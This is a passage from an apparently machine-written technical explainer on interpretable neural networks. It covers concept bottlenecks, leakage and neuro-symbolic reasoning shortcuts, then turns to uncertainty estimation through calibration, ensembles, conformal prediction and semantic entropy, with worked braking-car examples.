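The objection is weaker against the Simplex architecture, which is meant to prevent a particular kind of harm without explaining anything. If the monitor can always stop the car in time, the car will not hit an obstacle the monitor measures, however badly the network handles hard cases. But the monitor protects only against dangers that an engineer can define using reliable measurements. Nesti and colleagues gave their monitor laser distances and left the camera to the network, because distances from camera images are less reliable. Wang and Lin say that their rules are unsuitable for raw images, whose individual features have no meaning on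 their own. An engineer can easily write a rule about a distance below 0.1, but no short rule about the brightness of individual pixels will recognise a red light.

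## What happens when a network supplies concepts to explicit rules?

The rule "stop if there is a red light" is easy to write, but applying it requires finding the red light in an image, and engineers can use a neural network for that. In this two-stage design, the network estimates named concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", from the raw image, and rules or a simple model then compute the output from those estimates. The second stage is interpretable by design, but the first is still an ordinary neural network, so the explanation is only as good as the match between what the network detects and the concept's name.

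This approach has two main versions. In a concept bottleneck model, people label the concepts in the training data, and the second stage learns how to combine them. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, people write the rules, and the network usually has to learn the concepts from the final answers alone.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to convert almost any network into one that predicts concepts and then computes its output from them. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept. The part of the network that predicts the concepts is g and the part that combines them is f, so the output for an input x is f(g(x)), and x affects the output only through the predicted concepts.

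Training needs two losses, one for errors in the final answer y and one for errors in the concepts c. Joint training minimises their weighted sum over all the examples:

L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

λ determines how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network whose middle units have meaningless names. In sequential training, g first learns the concepts and f then learns from g's predictions. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's imperfect predictions only when the model is in use.

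Koh and colleagues tried all three on two sets of images. The first had 36,369 knee X-rays, and the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The second had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | X-ray grading (typical error in grades) | Birds (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
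| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a bone spur is only an artefact, she can change that value and the second stage recalculates the grade. In a simulation, filling in the true values of two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A standard network doesn't allow this. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird concepts from a standard network's internal values, they got 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even a concept they could read would be hard to change without changing other things.

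The simulation assumed that the person correcting the model makes no mistakes. For birds, it also assumed that all members of a species share the same concepts, so the simulated gains for birds are probably too high.

Concepts can also make a model less likely to be misled by backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for testing. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a wing colour, so the network sees that colour against many backgrounds and is less likely to confuse it with the scenery.

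### When concepts carry hidden information

Concept estimates are usually numbers, and these can encode information beyond the named concept, a problem researchers call leakage. In a version of the braking controller with a single concept, "fast", scored from 0 to 1, joint training might produce a score of 0.90 for a fast car on a clear road and 0.99 for a fast car near an obstacle. Both scores are close to 1, so the concept loss is small. The second stage can then brake whenever the score exceeds 0.95. The car brakes at the right times, but the explanation "because the car is fast" leaves out the obstacle.

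Leakage also interferes with corrections. If an engineer confirms that the car is fast by entering a score of 1, the car will brake on a clear road. Real models may behave similarly. When Koh and colleagues reduced λ to 0.01 on the X-rays, entering the true concepts made the grades slightly worse. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that corrections increased the average error on SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, under both sequential and joint training, and suggests leakage as a possible reason.

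*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) compares saliency maps from bottleneck models with maps from a reference model that receives the true concepts. The two sets of maps did not correlate highly under joint or sequential training. Because saliency maps have weaknesses of their own, this is weaker evidence than a failed correction, but it suggests the same fault.

A concept bottleneck model can classify images accurately even when its concepts are meaningless. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts of an existing method, VLG-CBM, with random words. The resulting bird classifier was about as accurate as a network without a bottleneck, although each prediction relied on only one or two "concepts" on average. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in pictures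 of those species, so a unit that learns the concept has practically learned to recognise the species, whatever the word is. When De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in every picture instead, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random words.

Leakage is easier when there are many concepts. Once there are about half as many concepts as internal values in the network, a weighted sum of the concept scores can roughly reconstruct those values, whatever the concepts are named. One defence is to limit how many concepts contribute to a decision. De Santis and colleagues measure this by multiplying each concept's score by its weight and counting how many of the largest results are needed to reach 95% of the total. With contributions of 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the count is three. Keeping the average count near five reduced leakage, but models built on random words were still much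 more accurate than chance, so some leakage remained.

### How a probability passes through a rule

In a neuro-symbolic predictor the second stage consists of logic that people wrote, so it cannot learn to exploit small differences between scores in the same way. The difficulty is that logic works with true and false, while a network gives probabilities. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, handles this by considering every combination of concepts:

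p(answer | image) = Σ p(c | image), summed over all combinations c for which the rules give that answer

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats them as independent. The rule requires a stop for a red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) or both (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), so the probability of "stop" is the sum of these, 0.92.

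The calculation consists of sums and products, so gradient descent can work backwards through it and adjust the network. In this example, a small increase in the red-light probability raises p(stop) by 0.8 times that amount, while the same increase in the pedestrian probability raises it by only 0.1 times that amount. Suppose the picture shows a pedestrian and no red light. The label "stop" is correct, but training will push the network mostly towards "red light", the wrong concept, because that concept already had the higher probability.

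DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any answer that contradicts the rules. This guarantees that the answer is consistent with the predicted concepts, but those concepts may be wrong. The number of possible combinations of concepts doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so 30 concepts have more than a billion. DeepProbLog often avoids listing them all by rewriting the rules in a more compact form, but no such shortcut works for every set of rules.

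Other systems connect the two stages differently. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Abductive learning starts from the correct answer, finds the combinations of concepts that would produce it, and trains the network on the one closest to its own prediction. Another approach adds the logic to the training loss, but the trained network can still break the rules.

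### Right answers from wrong concepts

The driving network is trained only on the labels "stop" and "go", not on which pictures contain pedestrians, so it can get every label right while confusing pedestrians with another concept. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call such cases reasoning shortcuts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, they gave the first systematic analysis of these shortcuts and concluded that they cast doubt on the trustworthiness and interpretability of existing neuro-symbolic systems.

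Suppose one network has learned the concepts correctly and another has swapped them. Their decisions differ only when engineers reuse the networks in an ambulance and add a rule that lets it drive on in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

| Picture shows | Swapped network detects | Ordinary rule, either network | Emergency, correct network | Emergency, swapped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
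| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Under the ordinary rule, no number of test drives would tell the networks apart by their decisions. In the emergency, the swapped network drives at a pedestrian, which the new rule allows even though the rule itself is sensible.

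The swap does no harm to the car's driving if the car only ever uses the ordinary rule. Marconato and colleagues accept that systems with reasoning shortcuts remain usable where only accurate answers matter. But the car's explanations are still wrong, since it will report a red light when it stops for a pedestrian. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true would be equally misleading, because the network's "pedestrian" stands for a red light.

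Nobody knows how common reasoning shortcuts are in deployed systems, but they appear in many research benchmarks. On two of these benchmarks, the standard version of DeepProbLog scored only 4% and 25% for recognising concepts.

### Why shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine how many shortcuts a task has. The most important for the driving example is the rule, because three different combinations of concepts all lead to "stop". If the network can learn any mapping, it can assign each of the three kinds of stop picture to any of these three combinations. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. Adding a third concept that the rule ignores, such as "green light", raises the number of shortcuts to 186,623.

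The training data can also allow shortcuts. A network that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums might be trained only on a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. It could then read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 determines the value of all four digits. More data doesn't help in the driving example, because the swapped network gives the right answer for every possible picture.

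The other two factors are the training objective, which may not reward correct concepts, and the flexibility of the network. Suppose a network reads two bits and is trained only on whether they differ. If it processes both bits at once, there are 15 shortcuts. If it has to process each bit separately and in the same way, only one remains: reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. But a street photograph doesn't divide as neatly into a part with the pedestrian and a part with the traffic light.

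### Checking a task for shortcuts

It would be useful to know before training whether the rules allow shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that deciding this is coNP-complete. A single wrong assignment of concepts that satisfies all the rules is enough to show that a task has a shortcut, and we can check such an assignment quickly. To show that the task has none, we have to rule out every wrong assignment. This is as hard as any problem in coNP, and no known method solves every case quickly. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is believed to be harder still, and finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes them is NP-hard.

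Even tiny tasks can be ambiguous. Suppose four images show the digits 0 to 3, and the only rules are that the first and last digits sum to 3 and that the middle two sum to 3. Eight ways of assigning the four digits to the images satisfy both rules. Takemura and colleagues show that checking whether any two concepts can trade places is not enough to find all such shortcuts, because some rules, such as those based on clock arithmetic, allow three or more concepts to rotate even though no two can be swapped.

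These are worst-case results, and real rule sets may be much easier. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for alternative assignments and adds rules until only the intended one remains. They tested the approach on eight benchmark tasks. They concentrate on one-to-one assignments, such as a swap, but the program can also search for cases where several inputs share one concept. For larger tasks, a tool called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts instead of finding each one.

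After training, the best check is to compare the predicted concepts with human labels. Without labels, engineers can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. If the concepts differ even though all the networks give accurate answers, at least some of the networks have learned shortcuts. Matching concepts are less informative, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

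### Preventing shortcuts

Labelling concepts in the training data is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of human work. A flexible network may learn the labelled combinations of concepts correctly and still get others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination.

Changing the rules sometimes takes less work. For the driving network, engineers could add a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, a network that swaps pedestrians and red lights would output both red and green, which the new rule forbids. This approach doesn't work for a network that reads digits to be added, because the rules of addition are fixed.

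Training on a second task with the same concepts can also help, depending on the task. In the digit example with two sums, learning which digit is larger doesn't remove all the shortcuts. Adding the product still leaves the order of the digits open, although Marconato and colleagues recommend it and say it leaves only the correct reading. For example, a sum of 9 and a product of 20 show that the digits are 4 and 5 but not which is which. Training on the sum, the product and which digit is larger leaves only the correct reading.

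Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need very few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. For each concept, they average the points of a few labelled examples to get a prototype. The probability that a new image shows a concept depends on its squared distance from that concept's prototype, compared with its distances from the alternatives:

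p(c | x) = exp(−distance²(x, c)) / Σ exp(−distance²(x, c′))

If "4" and "9" are the only two options and an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "4" and 3 from the prototype for "9", the probability of "4" is 0.88. During training, images without concept labels still have to satisfy the rules, but how strongly the rules favour a concept for an image depends on how close the image is to that concept's prototype. An ordinary network has no prototypes to guide it on unlabelled images, so it may satisfy the rules with any concepts that fit them, even wrong ones.

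Prototypes with one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit task, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of shapes. F1 combines precision (how often a reported concept is present) with recall (how often a present concept is reported), averaged here over all concepts. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is plausible for digits and simple shapes but less certain for pedestrians in traffic.

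Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images. But in the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four remedies that researchers have tried on this dataset, including prototypes and even direct labelling of the concepts, prevented all shortcuts. The remedies that work on small puzzles are therefore not yet enough for an engineer to assume that a network's "pedestrian" concept represents pedestrians.

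### Does built-in interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin, who favors built-in interpretability, argues that post hoc explanations can mislead and that most problems don't require them. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Délétie and Sarker contrast this with the view of Gilpin and colleagues, who accept post hoc explanations as long as users know their limits. These explanations work with almost any system, so people can keep their most accurate model.

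Leakage and reasoning shortcuts weaken Rudin's point about misleading explanations, at least for two-stage designs. The second stage shows exactly how the concepts led to the answer, which no post hoc method can guarantee. But if the concept labelled "fast" also encodes distance, or the one labelled "red light" actually represents a pedestrian, a reader may be misled just as badly, and may be less suspicious because the explanation is built in.

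The evidence on accuracy depends on whether the list of concepts covers what the task requires. Koh and colleagues' X-ray models lost no accuracy, but their ten concepts are the ones radiologists use to assign the arthritis grade. The bird models did lose accuracy. *Concept frustration* (2026) makes the general point that a bottleneck may do worse than a black box when the answer depends strongly on concepts missing from the list.

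People often don't know the right list in advance. Language models can suggest one, but for pictures of skin lesions their suggestions included "warm to the touch". De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, therefore take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the first one's internal activity into distinct features, produces candidate concepts.
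2. A language model that can process images compares ten pictures that activate a feature strongly with ten that do not, and gives the feature a name.
3. The same language model marks whether the concept is present in up to about 1,000 pictures.
4. A new concept layer learns from these marks, and a simple weighted sum turns the concepts into an answer.

The third step is necessary because the name is only a guess about what the feature detects. Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy when about five concepts account for 95% of a decision.

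| Task | Original network | New method | Best earlier concept method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method is clearly the best of the concept methods, but on skin lesions it still makes about a third more errors than the original network. De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that black boxes still perform better. The article describes the limit as five concepts per prediction, but five is an average and some predictions use more.

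In return, the errors are easier to trace. The model misclassified one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. Setting that concept to zero gave the right diagnosis. But the model doesn't show why it detected the nests, because the step from image to concept is still a black box.

### Concepts inside a language model

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, too many to list by hand. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with named concepts built in from the start of training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion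 tokens of text with these concepts.

The concept module sits between the main network and the layer that scores possible tokens. Each concept contributes to each token's score, so users can see exactly how much it added and can strengthen or suppress it without retraining the model. The module makes up 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that its share would fall below 1% in the largest models.

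This bottleneck lets information pass outside the named concepts, unlike the one Koh and colleagues built, because no list could cover everything a text might need. Unnamed features and a remainder also contribute to the scores. The contributions add up exactly to the scores, but if the unnamed part is large for some output, the named concepts explain little of that output.

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept module's effect on performance by training two kinds of language model, each with and without it. One kind writes a token at a time, and the other, like Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens. Over a thousandfold range of training compute, the module caused a small, fixed disadvantage. The concepts also became easier to interpret as compute increased. The models predicted them more accurately, and a larger part of each output came through concepts instead of the remainder.

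Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of training with less compute. The experiment with matched pairs of models is better evidence because it changes only the concept module. It suggests that language models lose little accuracy when the designers include the concepts from the start and leave room for information outside the concept list. However, that information has no named concepts for a person to check.

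## How can a network signal that it may be wrong?

Uncertainty estimation lets a system signal that its output may be wrong. Depending on the method, the system reports a confidence, returns several possible answers instead of one, or declines to answer. Even a faithful explanation doesn't show how likely an output is to be wrong. For example, the four-row table in the first section explains the braking network completely, but it doesn't identify the network's failure to stop slow cars as an error.

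### Why a softmax output is not a reliable probability

A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all classes j

These numbers look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't tie them to how often the network is right. Suppose we turn the braking network into a classifier by giving "brake" a raw score of k(y − 0.5) and "don't brake" a raw score of 0. The network brakes in the same situations whether k is 1 or 10, but at s = 0.8 and d = 0.3, where y = 1.2, the probability of "brake" rises from 0.67 to 0.999.

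Training tends to increase k. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right class. Here, raising k from 1 to 10 lowers that loss from 0.40 to 0.001 without changing any decisions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during a phase of training in which the probabilities got worse.

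Unfamiliar inputs make the problem worse. If a faulty sensor reports a speed of 5 on a scale that ends at 1, with d = 0.3, the braking score rises to 5.4. Even with k = 1, the network then brakes with 99.3% confidence, far more than for the ordinary car above, because its formula continues in a straight line beyond the data. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), reports that real image classifiers also often give confident answers for pictures unlike any they were trained on.

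### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each bin B:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |share correct in B − average confidence in B|

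Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.8, which is 0.1 below the confidence, while accuracy in the second bin matches the confidence. The first bin holds 60% of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

A low ECE does not make a confidence figure useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to doubt because every answer has the same confidence. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Researchers therefore often report two other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome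 (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

Guo and colleagues correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that minimises the loss on labelled examples held out of training. A T above 1 lowers the confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. For the braking network with k = 10, a T of 5 would reduce the confidence at s = 0.8 and d = 0.3 from 99.9% to 80%.

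| Task and network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Bird species, 50-layer network | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet, 161-layer network | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| News articles by topic (20 News) | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| News articles by topic (Reuters) | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Finding T takes a fraction of a second. More flexible corrections sometimes did much worse. One with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49% because it fitted the peculiarities of the held-out examples.

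Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, but later networks do not always follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

Temperature scaling corrects the average confidence on familiar data, but it cannot help with the faulty speed sensor, where the rescaled braking network would still be more than 99.9% confident. A single confidence figure does not show whether the training data covered the input.

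### Comparing many possible networks

One way to check whether the training data covered an input is to compare the outputs of different networks that fit that data equally well. Suppose every training example for the braking network had s + d ≤ 1. Then h2 is off for all of them, so its output weight could be −1 or −2 without changing the network's output on any training example. At s = 0.9 and d = 0.6, however, a weight of −1 gives a score of 0.7 and the car brakes, while a weight of −2 gives 0.2 and it does not.

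A Bayesian neural network keeps both possibilities open:

1. Before training, choose a prior p(w), which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights w.
2. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of settings that fit the data D well and lower the rest. The result is the posterior, p(w | D).
3. Average the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior: p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

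If the weights −1 and −2 are equally probable and k = 10, the two networks give "brake" probabilities of 0.88 and 0.05 at s = 0.9 and d = 0.6. Their average is 0.46, which is close to even odds. Wherever h2 is off, the two networks give the same probability, so averaging doesn't change it.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews the approximations. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that follow the posterior more closely but needs much more computing. Studies that used Markov chain Monte Carlo as a reference found that the approximations needing less computing often differ substantially from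 it.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, and use the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani showed that this can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. One weakness is that the spread depends on how often units drop out, which an engineer chooses. In the braking network, dropping h1 changes the score drastically even for situations that the training data covered well.

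Deep ensembles are simpler still. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, run all of them on each input and average their probabilities. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, but Gillis and Trappenberg consider their uncertainty estimates the gold standard. They attribute this to diversity, since separate training runs can reach quite different solutions, whereas most methods that need less computation explore variations on one. The networks can still share a mistake. If every training picture of a horse has the same tag in the corner, all five may learn to rely on the tag and give similar predictions.

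### Measuring evidence in one pass

Evidential networks try to avoid the cost of repeated runs by estimating how much evidence there is for each class. The network outputs an amount of evidence e ≥ 0 per class, and its probabilities follow from

α_c = 1 + e_c, S = Σ α_c, p(class c) = α_c / S

If there is no evidence for either "brake" or "don't brake", each has a probability of 0.5 and S = 2. If the evidence for each is 49, the probabilities are still 0.5, but S = 100. The number of classes divided by S, a common measure of missing evidence, falls from 1 to 0.02. An ordinary softmax would give each class 0.5 in both cases.

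A training example shows the right answer but not how much evidence the network should have reported. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that minimising a loss does not reward a network for reporting this second kind of uncertainty faithfully. Accuracy can also suffer. *EVINAM* (Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues, 2026) combines evidential outputs with networks that add up a separate contribution from each input, so that users can see both the contributions and the uncertainty. It performed about as well as comparable models when predicting numerical values, but in letter recognition it was right only 48% of the time, compared with 88% for an ensemble of similar additive networks.

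### Splitting uncertainty into noise and ignorance

When an ensemble's prediction is uncertain, its members may all have low confidence, or they may give different answers with high confidence. Engineers want to distinguish these cases because they call for different remedies. The first suggests aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, such as fog that hides the road, and more training examples of the same kind will not remove it. The second suggests epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, so more data should help.

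The standard way to separate them uses entropy, which measures in bits how undecided a probability is. For two classes,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even chance. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is whatever remains.

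| Members' probabilities of "brake" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the first row, each member has an entropy of H(0.9) = H(0.1) = 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from their disagreement. This remainder is the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. In the second row, knowing which member is right would not reduce the uncertainty, because the members give the same prediction.

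### Can anyone measure the split?

Recent work gives several reasons to doubt that these two numbers measure noise and ignorance. One is that the same variability may count as either, depending on the inputs and the type of model, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg call the distinction a modelling convention. Fog is irreducible noise for a car with only a camera, but adding radar could remove much of the uncertainty.

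Another objection, made in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), is that mutual information measures how far the members' predictions diverge, which is not the same as ignorance. If we represent complete ignorance by spreading the members' probabilities for "brake" evenly between 0 and 1, the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits. It rises to a full bit if half the members are certain of "brake" and the other half are certain of "don't brake", though such an ensemble hardly represents knowing less.

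*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) favours splitting the variance instead of the entropy. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, this gives an epistemic part of 0.16 and an aleatoric part of 0.09. The variance split has better mathematical properties in some respects, but it also ranks the two opposed camps (0.25) above the even spread (0.08). *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that such results follow from the loss chosen to define uncertainty, so whether the even spread should score higher depends on that choice. This is a fair defence of the formula, but an engineer deciding whether to collect more data still has to pick a loss.

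The two estimates also tend to rise and fall together in practice. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a 2024 benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 for a group of methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In other tests, deep ensembles separated the two estimates best, but no method separated them fully. The supposedly epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the actual amount of noise in the data when the network was pretrained, compared with 0.312 when it was trained from scratch.

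Part of the problem is that a small ensemble cannot produce certain combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. If two members give "brake" an average probability of 0.95, they differ most when one gives it 1 and the other 0.9. The total uncertainty is then 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 are aleatoric and only 0.05 epistemic, a share of 18%. With the same average, ten members could reach an epistemic share of 65%, and twenty could reach 100% if nineteen gave "brake" a probability of 1 and one gave it 0.

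Larger networks are usually more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where the epistemic part has to be small. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% as the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters. Adding members to the ensemble increased the share again, with the same data and type of network, so the low share is not good evidence that bigger networks are mostly limited by noisy data.

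Disagreement within an ensemble is still a good reason to be careful with its output. But the available evidence doesn't support reading "53% epistemic" as a measurement of how much more data would help.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far offer estimates with no guarantee. Split conformal prediction turns any model's estimates, even poor ones, into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. For 90% coverage, the procedure is:

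1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the 99 scores and call the 90th smallest q.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose own score is at most q.

If q = 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. For a car with a "brake" probability of 0.95, the set is just "brake". At 0.6, the set contains both answers, so the engineer can see that the model doesn't single out one answer at this level of coverage.

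The proof assumes only that the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. Suppose we knew the right answer for the new case and could compute its score. Without ties, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set includes the right answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This happens when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only increase this probability. In general, with n calibration examples, we use the score at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Rounding 90% of 99 to 89 and using the 89th score would give only 89% coverage.

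The 90% is an average over repeated draws of both the calibration examples and the new case. For any one set of 99 calibration examples, the long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. More importantly, the guarantee does not apply to each case or each kind of case. If a tenth of all drives happen at night, a system whose sets are always right by day and always wrong at night still has 90% coverage. The guarantee is much weaker than the worst-case guarantees that are the goal of verification, but it requires no knowledge of the network's weights and holds for a network of any size.

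### What happens when the data change

Calibration and conformal coverage both rely on new data resembling the calibration data. If a car's calibration examples come from summer and half of its winter cases score above q, coverage in winter falls to 50%, and the drop goes undetected unless someone checks the system against new labels.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared many uncertainty methods on data that differed increasingly from the training data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises their result as a decline in both accuracy and calibration. The networks became overconfident as they made more mistakes, which is more dangerous than if their confidence had fallen with their accuracy. The 2021 paper found a smaller decline in newer image classifiers.

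The alternative is to detect unfamiliar inputs and treat them separately. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, groups this task with uncertainty estimation. Christensen and colleagues tested detection by withholding three of the ten classes in each dataset from training and checking whether ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were more uncertain about them. Detection improved with more members and with larger networks. But the aleatoric estimate often detected the withheld classes better than the epistemic estimate, which is the one supposed to respond to them.

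Some newer methods estimate uncertainty from distance instead of disagreement. They compare a network's internal values for an input with those for the training examples, and report high uncertainty if the input is far from all of them. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though they need only one network and one pass.

These benchmarks use obviously new kinds of object, but in practice the change may be subtle. Chapagai and colleagues took chest X-ray classifiers from a US hospital to Hanoi, where the images still showed ordinary chests. Yet even the more confident half of one network's positive findings there included many false alarms.

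### Confidence in language models

A language model gives a probability for each token it writes, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. That product is a poor measure of confidence because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy of the four wordings is 1.85 bits, which suggests considerable doubt, even though nine of the ten answers mean Paris. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before calculating the entropy, which is then only 0.47 bits.

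The calculation needs several answers to each question and a way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, usually another language model. It can't detect an error that appears in every answer, because identical answers have an entropy of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say researchers have not settled what confidence or correctness should mean for long answers that contain many claims.

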